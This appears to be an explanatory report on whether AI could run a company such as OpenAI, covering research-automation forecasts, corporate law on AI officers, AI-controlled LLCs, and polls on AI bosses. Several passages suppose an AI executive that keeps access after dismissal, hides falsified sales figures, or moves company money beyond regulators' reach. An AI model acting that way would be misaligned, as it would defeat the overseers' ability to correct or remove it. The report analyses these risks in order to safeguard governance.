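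How much human staff limit an AI company's overall progress is disputed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Mythos is one of Anthropic's models) contains a guess that AI progress would double if AI made the staff about five times faster. Anthropic's own estimate implied that the staff would have to be about 40 times faster. If Anthropic was right, a company could automate much of its staff's work with little change in its results.

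People's habits and knowledge also matter. Altman admitted in August that he still went through his email by hand. In Anthropic's study of customers, 15% of sessions with a novice at the task ended in verified success, compared with 28–33% of sessions with people who had at least intermediate knowledge. A company that lost the people who understood its business might therefore get less out of the same AI.

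AI agents would also have to wait for people outside the company. In an afternoon, an agent could prepare an application to build a data centre, but the local council may meet only once a month. An auditor has to sign the accounts, a bank has to agree to a loan, and large customers often want weeks to check new software before using it. A finance division would spend more of its time waiting for these people than a research division does.

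These bottlenecks are good reasons to expect slower progress, but they are weaker evidence against Altman's prediction. The people in a division could set the pace for everything else while doing only 15% of the tasks, which would leave AI with 85%. The bottlenecks would matter much more if he meant 85% of the decisions, because approvals, priorities and judgments about people are decisions.

Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI research from accelerating further over the next year. This is evidence against the sceptics, but it is hard to weigh because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. Mowshowitz (2026) notes the redaction in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors). The finding is also about research, which depends less on outside approval than most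 of a company's work does.

### When might AI match the best experts?

METR's assessment led several forecasters to bring their dates forward. The largest change came from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. On 10 November, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately and substantially slowed development. A superhuman AI researcher here roughly means AI so good that a company would rather keep it and fire all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would do better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

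The forecasters estimated from METR's findings that AI was making progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate, then used several methods to project when AI would become a superhuman researcher. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave a date by the end of 2027, and extending Anthropic's ratings of automation gave late 2027. Employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up gave mid-2028. The forecasters' full model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate.

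These methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement means less than it usually would. They depend heavily on a single company, whose automation ratings come from Claude and whose employees may overestimate how much AI helps them. The forecasters had also recently been confident in different dates. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that their dates had hardly changed, and even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. Their forecasts have moved a long way in the three months since, and could move back.

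Anthropic's ratings also give a rough date for Altman's prediction. The share of research that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, or about four percentage points a month. At that pace it would reach 85% around October 2027, two years after Altman spoke. This estimate rests on only two data points, and the last tasks may well be the hardest. But the writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects faster progress. He extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might be close to doing all of it by the end of that year.

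If the AI Futures Project is right and OpenAI keeps up with Anthropic, Altman's prediction about a division will come true early, whether measured by tasks or by decisions. An AI that beats top experts at virtually everything would presumably also run a company better than its chief executive, so his other prediction, which he made only for "someday", could come true before 2028. OpenAI's board might still choose not to appoint it.

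The forecast depends on companies not slowing down, but they may already be slowing. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), citing Ars Technica, reports that in late November Anthropic paused training its next model and introduced a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement. OpenAI proposed its limits on superintelligence around the same time. If such measures last, they could delay an AI-run research division more than any technical bottleneck.

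Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, also shortened his timeline for superintelligence in November. Earlier in the year, he would have put it at least most of a decade away, but Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that he now expects it by 2030. Patel explained in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason. He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or by about the end of 2028. That would be in time for Altman's prediction about a division, if the division is OpenAI's research. An AI able to run the whole company would follow by 2030.

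On Patel's podcast in April 2025, the researcher Ege Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu said they expected AGI to be decades away. They argued that AI progress depends on computing power and other inputs as well as research, so automating the researchers would speed it up less than many people expect. They said this well before METR's assessment, so they didn't take into account the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

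Even if AGI is that far off, Altman could still be right about a division, because agents can do 85% of one division's tasks long before AI can do everything. They would be much less likely to also make 85% of its important decisions by 2029, and an AI better than Altman at his own job might not arrive before he retires.

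## Could an AI legally be a company's chief executive?

Even if an AI became better than Altman at running OpenAI, the board would need a lawful way to put it in charge. Delaware law governs OpenAI Group, and it bars an AI from the board of directors. It has no equally clear rule for chief executives, but it is written as though every officer is a person, and an AI is not legally a person. OpenAI could still let an AI make most of the company's decisions, as long as people hold the offices, sign the documents and can overrule the AI.

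### Directors and officers

Directors oversee the company as a group, by meeting and voting, and many have other jobs. Officers, such as the chief executive and the head of finance, run the company between those meetings with the powers the board gives them. One person can be both a director and an officer, as Altman is. If an AI succeeded him, his board seats would have to go to people or stay empty.

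The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* requires a board of one or more members, "each of whom shall be a natural person", meaning a human being. A Delaware corporation therefore could not give an AI a vote on its board, as a Kazakh wealth fund did.

The next section of the statute, on officers, does not require them to be human. A company can create whatever officer positions and titles it wants through its bylaws or board, and it does not need to call anyone chief executive. Someone in favour of AI officers could argue that Delaware's legislators required directors to be human and deliberately left that requirement out for officers.

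The rest of the section weakens that argument. It allows the same "person" to hold several offices, provides for vacancies caused by an officer's death, and requires enough officers to sign the company's documents. In law, "person" usually includes companies as well as humans, but not software. The absence of the word "natural" therefore better supports letting another company serve as an officer than letting an AI do so. No Delaware court seems to have decided either question.

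### What a board can hand over

Directors and officers owe the company a fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act with care and loyalty. Care means informing themselves properly before they decide. Loyalty means acting in good faith and putting the company's interests ahead of their own. If they breach the duty, shareholders can sue and a court can order them to pay.

This threat doesn't work on an AI, which has no money of its own. Criminal law has the same problem. *Algorithmic Criminal Liability in Greenwashing* (2025) points out that nobody can imprison an AI or fine it separately from the company that owns it. Some lawyers would solve this by making AI systems legal persons, an idea that the European Parliament raised in 2017. But *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) objects that people already hide behind companies to commit fraud, and that legal personhood for AI would make this worse. American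 judges are unlikely to create this status themselves. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) cites a 2021 survey of US court decisions that found little support among judges for extending legal personality.

The duty of loyalty raises another difficulty. Suppose an airline used an OpenAI model as its chief executive, and the model decided to buy more services from OpenAI. Delaware's conflict-of-interest rules cover deals in which a director, officer or controlling shareholder has an interest. If the AI is none of these, the rules might not cover the deal, even though OpenAI would gain from it.

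The law is much more permissive about delegating work to an AI. The Delaware Code requires a corporation's business to be managed "by or under the direction of" its board. The phrase "under the direction of" lets directors delegate daily management, as large companies do, and does not prevent them from delegating part of it to software.

Some decisions have to stay with the directors. For example, they must approve a merger agreement before it goes to the shareholders. A board can pass many of its powers to a committee, but only directors can sit on one, and a committee cannot change the bylaws. A company's certificate of incorporation, its founding document, can give the board's powers to someone else, but the statute says that this must be a "person or persons".

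Delaware's courts also require directors to make a good-faith effort to have serious problems reported to them, and not to ignore warnings. Directors who appointed an AI and then stopped asking what it was doing would breach this duty, though nobody would have much reason to sue until something went wrong.

### Why a person has to sign

Companies listed on American stock exchanges face a stricter rule. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at companies such as Enron and WorldCom, whose chief executives claimed not to have known about them. For every quarterly and annual report, the act requires the chief executive and the finance chief to certify that they have read it, that it contains no important falsehood as far as they know, and that they have checked the company's internal controls. Neither can have someone else sign for them under a power of attorney.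 Anyone who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if they did so wilfully.

The rule works by making a particular person afraid not to check the accounts, and having an AI sign would not have that effect. A company could not avoid the rule by giving an AI the title of chief executive, because the act also covers "persons performing similar functions". A human would still have to certify the report and know enough about the company to do so honestly.

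OpenAI does not have to meet this requirement yet. In June 2026 it filed confidential paperwork for a share listing, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that the company now plans to list in the first half of 2027. An AI would face fewer legal obstacles to taking Altman's title if OpenAI appointed it before the listing.

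### Britain and Australia

British law is looser than Delaware's about who can be a director. The Companies Act 2006 requires every company to have at least one director who is a natural person, but the others may be companies. Parliament passed a ban on most corporate directors in 2015, but the government had still not brought it into force ten years later. An AI could in practice control a company that holds a board seat, though the board would still need at least one human director.

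British law also treats someone whose instructions a company's directors usually follow as a "shadow director", with some of a director's duties. If a board regularly followed an AI's instructions, the AI could not be a shadow director, because it is not a person, but the company that controlled it might be. That would matter to OpenAI if it ever sold AI chief executives to other firms.

Australia's definition of an officer is broader still. It includes any person who takes part in a corporation's decisions or can significantly affect its finances, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). An engineer who set the goals of an AI chief executive could therefore be an officer, whatever their job title. All three legal systems aim to hold a human being or a company responsible for what the AI does, although who that is may differ between them.

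### Bills to keep AI out of office

Several American states have considered settling the question by law. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would bar an AI from serving as "any officer, director, manager, or similar role" in a company and would void any such appointment. The AI's owner or user would be responsible for harm it caused, and its developer could also be liable if a defect caused the harm. Owners would have to supervise any AI that could affect people's welfare, property or safety. A court could make a parent company pay for damage if the parent had deliberately left a subsidiary without enough money to cover it.

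The bill has not become law. The Ohio House of Representatives' official status page, *House Bill 469*, shows it in the technology committee with no later step, and The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) listed it as pending in June 2026. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before Ohio's current General Assembly ends at the end of 2026.

Missouri's *HB 1769* has nearly the same ban. The Regulatory Review also counted a Missouri bill as pending in June, although unfinished bills lapse when the state's regular session ends in May. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* describes a similar bill in Wisconsin.

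Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed laws against AI personhood, and Oklahoma's House passed its own bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. Idaho's law, reprinted in *Idaho Legislation*, denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", and does not mention company officers. But if a state's company law assumes that officers are persons, a ban on AI personhood may still prevent an AI from serving as one.

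The sponsors have different motives. Ohio's appealed to the belief that God made humans in his image, while Oklahoma's wanted to stop companies from blaming accidents on their AI. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, which counts bills of this kind in twelve states, argues that the law can already hold several parties responsible for the same harm. It adds that a blanket ban could discourage later lawmakers from working out who should pay when highly independent AI systems cause damage. This is a fair criticism of the personhood bans, but less so of Ohio's and Missouri's bills, which name who is responsible.

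None of these bills would do much to stop OpenAI from appointing an AI chief executive. American courts normally apply the law of a company's state of incorporation to its internal affairs, including who may hold office. Ohio's ban would mainly bind companies incorporated there, though the bill's rules on harm could also affect a Delaware company whose AI hurt someone in Ohio. A similar ban in Delaware would affect OpenAI far more.

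OpenAI is based in California, where the legislature has passed the No Robo Bosses Act of 2026. The act would forbid employers to discipline or dismiss anyone solely on the basis of an automated decision, as Tobey, Carr and Atleson explain in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (2026). An employer who relied mainly on such a decision would have to have a person corroborate it and give the employee a notice. The bill was awaiting the governor's signature in mid-September. On 30 September, the governor announced that he had signed "first-in-the-nation worker protections", a description that would fit this bill (Governor of California, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). Under the act, an AI chief executive could recommend dismissing a Californian employee, but a person would have to check the case, as people at Andon Labs did when Luna recommended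 dismissing a shop worker.

### A company with no people in it

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that American law already allows software to control a company completely. His argument is about the limited liability company, or LLC, a flexible kind of business. Its owners, called members, can set most of its rules in a contract known as the operating agreement. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

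1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC does whatever a particular AI system decides.
3. The founder transfers the AI's hardware and any rights in its software to the LLC.
4. The founder leaves.

The LLC then has no members, and its operating agreement gives legal force to the AI's decisions. The AI can use the LLC to own property, sign contracts and hire a lawyer if someone sues, though the AI itself is still not a legal person.

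Matthew Scherer, Bayern's main critic, objects to the fourth step. He expects courts to refuse to let an LLC continue once its only member has left, because this would defeat the purpose of the statutes even if it fits their wording. Bayern replies that the founder can avoid the problem by creating two LLCs and making each a member of the other before leaving both. Each LLC's only member is then the other LLC. An operating agreement can also leave human members in place but make it practically impossible for them to agree on any change. On an Oxford law blog, Bayern (2019) asks what real difference there is between an LLC with no members and one with thousands who can act only unanimously.

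That is a strong reply to Scherer on how the statutes work, but judges sometimes refuse to enforce clever arrangements that make them uneasy. Bayern's plan would also need to work in only one state, because other states would normally recognise the company. He told Cambridge University Press (2021) that Vermont and Wyoming had already passed statutes that come close to protecting such arrangements.

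Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, thinks the survival of the human race may depend on rejecting the idea. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) presents companies run by AI as much less dangerous, because the state creates corporations and can use dissolution as an off-switch. This would work well on a small company. But officials would hesitate to dissolve a large one that many others rely on, and the AI might have moved the company's money elsewhere before a court ruled.

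The argument does not fit OpenAI Group today, because the company is a corporation and must have human directors. The argument fitted better when Altman spoke to Cowen, because OpenAI's main business was still an LLC, though a nonprofit controlled it. The restructuring turned that business into a corporation eleven days later.

A corporation might get around this by appointing an LLC as its chief executive, since Delaware does not expressly require officers to be natural persons. The LLC's operating agreement could then put an AI in control. Lawyers could challenge both steps, and the corporation's human directors could still dismiss the LLC. OpenAI has a simpler option, which Bayern mentions only in a footnote. An existing company can let an algorithm direct some of its activities, just as it could bind itself by an ordinary contract.

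### What OpenAI's own rules add

OpenAI also has to keep promises it made to two state attorneys general, who could have opposed its restructuring in October 2025. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains most of them, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar commitments. Both confirm the Foundation's power over the Group's board. California's also requires most of the Group's directors to be independent, so those directors can't be employees or managers.

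Neither document requires the chief executive to be human. But on questions of safety and security, the Group's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, not the shareholders' profits. Putting an AI in charge of a company that builds AI is surely such a question. The directors would therefore have to conclude that the appointment served the mission, and could not justify it by arguing that the AI would make more money than Altman.

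The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee would also have a say. It has an "effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the Group's board but can attend all its meetings. If the AI chief executive were an OpenAI model, the committee could presumably order the company to stop using it.

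The attorneys general might get advance notice of the plan. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to certain changes, such as a new mission or a change of control of the business. Appointing an AI would probably not count as a change of control, which normally means that someone else gets the voting shares. Delaware's list is vaguer and includes "significant changes in corporate governance", which would probably cover appointing an AI chief executive.

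People disagree about how much these rules are worth. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, an American consumer group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the Foundation's control "is illusory" because no one had seen it impose its values on the business. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring, said in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) that the result was a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

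Altman defended the structure to Fortune in September 2026, saying it exists so that OpenAI can put its mission ahead of profit when it has to (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). OpenAI did put its mission first when it paused training that month. But the company's managers could have ordered the pause themselves, so it is not evidence against Weissman's criticism of the Foundation.

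### An AI decides and a person signs

The most likely lawful arrangement is for a human to remain chief executive in name. The board would appoint a person and pass a resolution letting an AI make decisions worth up to a set amount, such as $50 million. The person would sign anything larger after the AI had explained its reasons, and the board would vote on mergers and the largest deals. Altman described a similar arrangement to Cowen, with himself as the public face, but here the person would also be legally responsible.

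The number of decisions the AI sends for signature matters because the signer needs time to check each one. At ten minutes each, 1,000 decisions a month would take about 167 hours, which is a full-time job. With 10,000 decisions, the signer would have about a minute for each in the same hours and would approve most of them on trust.

Suppose the AI decides to buy $10 billion of computing power over five years, the human chief executive signs, and the board approves. Demand then falls, and the company loses $3 billion. Several people might want someone to pay:

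- **The supplier** can hold OpenAI to the contract. The company cannot escape by arguing that an AI made the decision, since its own officer signed.
- **The shareholders** could sue the directors, but Delaware's courts do not punish an honest, informed decision just because it turned out badly. The shareholders would have to show something worse, such as that the directors had ignored warnings about the AI's forecasts.
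- **The company**, or shareholders acting for it, could sue the human chief executive for signing without checking properly.
- **A prosecutor** would need evidence of a crime, such as a report to investors that the signer knew was false.

The human officer makes the arrangement safer for the directors. The Delaware Code protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, on its officers and employees, or on an expert "person" chosen with reasonable care. An AI is not a person, so directors who relied on it directly might lose part of this protection. They would have a stronger claim to it if a human officer studied the AI's analysis and presented it as their own advice.

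That protection covers only directors. A Delaware company can also free its directors from paying damages for mere carelessness, but it cannot free officers when the company itself is suing. The officer could therefore run the greatest legal risk while having the least influence on the decision. A sensible person in that position would ask for good insurance, high pay and the right to refuse.

Who really runs the company depends on how the signer uses the right to refuse. A signer who often refuses is an ordinary chief executive with an AI adviser. If the signer approves everything, the AI is the chief executive in practice, and the signer may be breaching the duty of care. As a compromise, a board could let the signer reject the AI's decisions but not substitute others, so the AI would have to propose a new plan. The signer would then have a real veto, while the AI would still choose the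 company's direction.

Criminal law would leave a gap even if everyone did their job. If the AI inflated the company's sales figures and hid this so well that the person certifying its financial report honestly missed it, that person would not have knowingly certified a false report, and the AI could not be imprisoned. The company could still be fined and sued, but the cost would fall on its shareholders, who may be the people the false figures misled. At OpenAI, even a claim against the AI's developer would be a claim against the same company.

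### When the board dismissed Altman

All these arrangements rely on the board's power to dismiss a chief executive who does badly. OpenAI's history shows that this power can fail. On 17 November 2023, the board dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Altman had said that spring that the board could fire him, and legally he was right, but he was chief executive again within five days.

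The directors lost because the employees and Microsoft could hurt the company more than they could. *Sam Altman admits being pushed out of OpenAI was 'wild'* (Pringle, 2024) recounts that more than 700 employees signed a letter threatening to leave with Altman and Brockman. The first two names were Murati's and Ilya Sutskever's. Sutskever, the chief scientist, had taken part in the dismissal and now regretted it. Microsoft, which had reportedly invested more than $13 billion, hired Altman and offered to match the pay of anyone who followed him. Three of the four directors who had removed Altman then left the board.

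Altman said afterwards that "the board did have all of the power there", and he stressed how committed the staff were to OpenAI's mission. But he pointed out that a mass resignation would have destroyed the value of everyone's shares, which made up most of many employees' wealth. That made the threat to resign costly for employees and therefore easy to believe. Microsoft's offer reduced their risk by giving them somewhere else to work.

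An AI would probably inspire less personal loyalty, and it could not move to Microsoft and take the staff with it. Employees and investors might still fight to keep it if they thought it was making them rich. The Foundation could replace the Group's directors if they gave in to such pressure, but it could not force engineers to stay.

Practical control would matter more than loyalty. When a board dismisses a person, the company cancels their passwords and the remaining managers carry on. An AI chief executive might be handling payments, contracts and messages across the whole company, and a board resolution would not remove its access. The directors would need engineers who could do that, and managers who still understood the business well enough to take over. They would also need information from sources other than the AI, or they might never learn they had a reason to dismiss it.

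A board could prepare for having to dismiss an AI chief executive by keeping a human deputy, storing the most important passwords where the AI cannot reach them, and running the company without the AI for a week each year. If OpenAI could not get through that week, its directors would still have the legal right to dismiss the AI, but they would probably be afraid to use it.

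## Do employees, investors and the public want an AI chief executive?

When polled in 2026, Americans rejected an AI supervisor by about five to one, and most opposed replacing top executives with AI. People are more accepting in experiments, where they often give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's, and some stay just as motivated under an AI manager that pays them less. Altman told Tyler Cowen on Conversations with Tyler that people trust other people far more than an AI, "even if that's irrational", but this is true only in some situations.

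### What people tell pollsters

The best evidence on whether people would work for an AI comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Interviewers phoned 1,397 American adults between 19 and 23 March 2026 and asked whether they would accept an AI program as an immediate boss that assigned their work and set their hours. Only 15% were willing, and 80% were unwilling. Willingness was low in every generation, at 19% among millennials and 7% among people born before 1946. A single poll cannot show an increase, so this one does not support the claim in ARY News' *AI Manager Role Accepted by 15 Percent of Americans in New Poll* (2026) that Americans are "increasingly" saying yes.

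A supervisor who sets shifts is also very different from a chief executive, whom most employees of a large company never meet. A June 2026 survey by Watch Chest asked about replacing chief executives and other top executives with AI, which is closer to Altman's idea. According to Security Today's *Americans Oppose Replacing Corporate Leaders With AI* (2026), most of the 2,180 American adults surveyed were against it. The article does not include the exact question or an overall figure, but the results by age imply that roughly 30% were in favour.

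That would be twice the share willing to work under an AI supervisor, which makes sense if people mind a distant AI less than one that supervises them directly. But Watch Chest used SurveyMonkey, an online survey service, and the sample looks unreliable because support jumps so sharply between neighbouring groups. Support was 42% among people aged 45 to 60 and 17% among people over 60. It was 55% among people earning $150,000 to $199,999 and 16% among those earning under $50,000, whereas in Quinnipiac's poll the lowest earners were the most willing to have an AI supervisor.

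Quinnipiac also polled people on a case almost identical to Altman's doctor example, asking whom they would rely on if an AI tool were proven to read medical scans more accurately than a human. 14% chose the human alone, 3% the AI alone, and 81% both. Few people therefore insist on the human in the way Altman described. Wanting both may be reasonable, because an AI that beats a human may still do worse than the two together. But it would be a mistake if the human added nothing, as happened in the Kickstarter forecasting contest.

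Canadians gave similar answers. The accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) found that 72% consider human oversight essential even when AI performs accurately, and that two-thirds worry that organisations won't be accountable for harm done by AI. This supports what Altman said in July about people wanting someone to be responsible. In *Who should lead in the age of AI?*, a commentary on Canadian attitudes, Sandle (2026) expected the public to accept AI that improves executives' decisions, but warned that the damage to a company's reputation from replacing them could outweigh the gains.

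Other surveys seem to show the opposite. HRreview's *Move over, human bosses* reports a survey of more than 900 American workers by Resume Now, a company that sells career tools. In it, 66% thought AI-led management would make work fairer and more efficient, and 55% said algorithms could make better promotion decisions than people. Bersin (2024), in *Wakeup Call for HR*, describes a survey of 851 professionals in which 54% trusted AI more than their HR department and 27% trusted the department more. Mousicos (2026), in *Workers Are Asking AI Agents Questions Over Their Managers*, reports that workers were 17 times more likely to ask an AI agent an obvious question than to ask their manager.

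The surveys' results differ largely because they asked different questions. Quinnipiac asked whether people would accept an AI boss, while Resume Now asked whether AI would be better at something many human bosses do badly. Bersin's explanation is that people know managers are biased. An employee who lost a promotion to the boss's friend may well think an algorithm would have been fairer, but could still refuse to work for one. Resume Now's respondents wanted humans to keep the parts of management that need empathy or ethical judgment.

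In eWeek's *85% Reject an AI Boss*, a poll of a technology newsletter's readers, 13.4% said they might accept an AI boss with human oversight and a right of appeal. Only 1.3% would judge one purely by its results, as Altman proposed. Readers chose whether to answer, so the figures don't represent the public. However, people who read about technology every day might be expected to be more open to the idea than the public.

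### When people reject a better algorithm

Psychologists were studying this before AI agents existed. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to predict business students' performance from their application data. Some participants first watched a statistical model make 15 predictions and saw the true results. Others practised making predictions themselves, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine a cash bonus.

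The model was clearly better than the participants. In the first of the five studies, people would have earned an average of $1.78 by betting on the model and $1.38 by betting on themselves. But those who had watched the model work were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even if they had just seen it outperform them. Seeing its mistakes lowered their confidence in it, while their own larger mistakes lowered their confidence in themselves much less. The same happened in a task about airline passengers, where people's errors were almost twice the size of the model's.

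This is good evidence for the irrational distrust that Altman described, because it cost people money. However, *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found the reverse when people had not seen the algorithm fail. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice, and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, but some participants were told it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. On average, participants moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice if it was attributed to an algorithm, and 30% if it was attributed to other people.

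Logg and her co-authors also asked researchers to predict the outcome of a similar experiment, and the researchers expected people to prefer human advice. Altman made the same mistake if he meant that people generally trust humans more.

The two sets of results conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that in the 2015 studies, too, participants who had not seen the model perform chose it more often than a human. People seem willing to trust an algorithm until they see it make a mistake. That would be a serious problem for an AI chief executive, because a big company's bad decisions make the news. The AI might lose more trust over one failed product than a human would, even if its overall record were better.

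People also trust algorithms less when the alternative is their own judgment. Dietvorst and colleagues found that participants were more willing to bet on the model over a stranger than over themselves, and suggested that people may be more averse to an algorithm that would replace them. Logg and her co-authors found that people who make forecasts for a living gave the algorithm less weight than ordinary people did, and were less accurate as a result. An AI chief executive could therefore meet more resistance from the senior managers who report to it than from customers.

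People can be more willing to use an algorithm if they are allowed to adjust its forecasts slightly. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) describes an experiment in which 288 people predicted students' scores on a mathematics test. When they had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not use the model, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points on a 100-point scale, 76% chose it, and they changed the forecasts by less than five points on average. In a later experiment, allowing only smaller adjustments did not affect how many people chose the model.

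A board might react in the same way. Directors who would never appoint an AI with full powers might accept one if they could change a few of its decisions. They might then rarely do so, and risk overestimating their control. This evidence only suggests how a board would behave, because adjusting a forecast by a few points is far easier than deciding whether to block a merger.

Whether people want an algorithm or a person also depends on the task. Earlier studies reviewed by Logg and her colleagues found that people preferred their friends' recommendations for books, films and jokes to an algorithm's, and were more likely to follow a doctor's advice to have an operation than a computer's. HR Reporter's *Canadians prefer human judgment over AI for high-stakes HR decisions* describes the same preference when someone's job or career is at stake. A chief executive both forecasts sales, where people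 may welcome an algorithm, and decides whom to dismiss, where they may prefer a person.

Altman expects resistance to fade as AI proves itself, and *In Praise of Computation* suggests that he is partly right. In the study, people choosing between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings divided about equally. Many moved towards the algorithm when they learned something about it, but many others did not change their minds.

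### What happens when people work for an AI

People tolerate an AI manager better than they say they would. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an experiment on Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. People with an AI manager performed as well, were as motivated and felt as fairly treated as those with a human one. Yet people surveyed in the same study strongly disapproved of replacing human managers with AI. Online workers rarely know their managers, so the experiment may understate what an office worker would miss. The review also reports that people feel lower in status when an algorithm manages them, because being managed that way implies that their work is simple.

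Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, built a more realistic workplace in the video game Minecraft. They gave 382 players three ten-minute rounds to make an iron pickaxe. After each round, a manager rated the player a beginner, intermediate or advanced, which paid nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents. Each player's manager was a human, one of two AI systems, or a human advised by an AI.

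Human managers paid workers an average of 29 cents a round, while an AI that followed fixed rules based on each worker's progress paid 18 cents. The AI's workers still felt as fairly treated and stayed as motivated. Workers who received a lower rating than they had given themselves felt wronged when the manager was human, but minded much less when it was this AI, probably because they did not take a machine's rating as a sign of disrespect.

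The other AI, which had learned from people's ratings of gameplay videos, paid only 11 cents, and players felt less motivated and less fairly treated. So people won't accept just any treatment from an AI, though the experiment can't show whether they objected to the lower pay or to the different way of judging. The players were mostly young men who worked for about 40 minutes and could not talk to one another. Real employees would compare their pay, and some would join a union.

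Dong and colleagues call their findings bad news, because they think anger at unfair treatment normally limits how badly employers behave. A board might see the same findings as a reason to appoint an AI. Either way, acceptance of an AI is a poor guide to whether it treats its workers well.

*The Wade Test* (Choudhury, Vanneste and Zohrehvand, 2024) reports an experiment in which employees of a company read answers from their chief executive and from an AI trained on the chief executive's earlier messages. They identified the source correctly 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They rated answers they thought came from the AI as less helpful, even when the chief executive had written them. A second study found that merely labelling an answer as the AI's made members of the general public rate it as less helpful.

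This fits Altman's experience with his inbox. If he stayed on as the public face while an AI made the decisions, as he has suggested, people might value the same decisions less if they knew an AI had made them. The company would therefore have a reason not to disclose the AI's role.

### Investors, directors and chief executives

A board would care most about investors' views, but there is little evidence about them. The University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024) reports an experiment in which 3,600 Americans saw US stock market forecasts from human analysts, AI, or both together. They preferred the human analysts. People who knew more about AI responded more to its forecasts, so the preference may weaken as AI becomes familiar. But relying on an AI's forecast takes much less trust than buying shares in a company that an AI runs.

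No survey seems to have asked a good sample of directors or large shareholders whether they would appoint an AI chief executive. The nearest substitutes are surveys of business leaders, usually paid for by companies that sell AI. For example, the software company Workday surveyed 2,950 decision makers and people in charge of introducing software. According to Fortune (2025), only 36% of those just exploring AI agents trusted their organisation to use them responsibly, compared with 95% of those furthest along. Using agents may build trust, but organisations that distrust them are also less likely to reach that stage.

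Chief executives worry more about a human rival who is better with AI than about being replaced by AI. Fortune (2025) reports that in a Harris Poll of 500 American and European chief executives for Dataiku, an AI company, 74% said they could lose their jobs within two years if they did not produce measurable gains from AI. They said the danger was that their boards would dismiss them for moving too slowly. In *CEOs are mandating that employees use AI. They're hardly using it themselves*, Zillman (2026) reports that American business leaders use AI less often than their workers do.

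### Executives who say AI could replace them

Several chief executives have agreed with Altman that AI could do their job. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, told the BBC in November 2025 that a chief executive's work may be one of the easier things for AI to do one day. Sebastian Siemiatkowski, who runs the Swedish payments company Klarna, wrote in January 2025 that AI could do every job, including his own, and that he found this gloomy.

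Such companies have built more modest tools, which help or imitate a chief executive who still makes the decisions. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was building an AI agent to help him do his job, for example by finding answers that he would otherwise have to get through layers of staff. ARY News reports that engineers at Uber made an AI model of their chief executive so they could rehearse their pitches to him. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025), a study of AI clones of managers, cites a report about a Klarna hotline on which an AI version of the chief executive answers customers' calls.

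Talking about their own replacement also helps these executives. Google sells AI, so Pichai's remark advertises what his company's products might do. Klarna had been shrinking its workforce and crediting AI, and job cuts sound fairer from a chief executive who says his own job is at risk too. Neither executive named a date, so they risked little by saying this. But a chief executive's pay depends on the board believing the job is hard, so most have a reason to say AI can't replace them.

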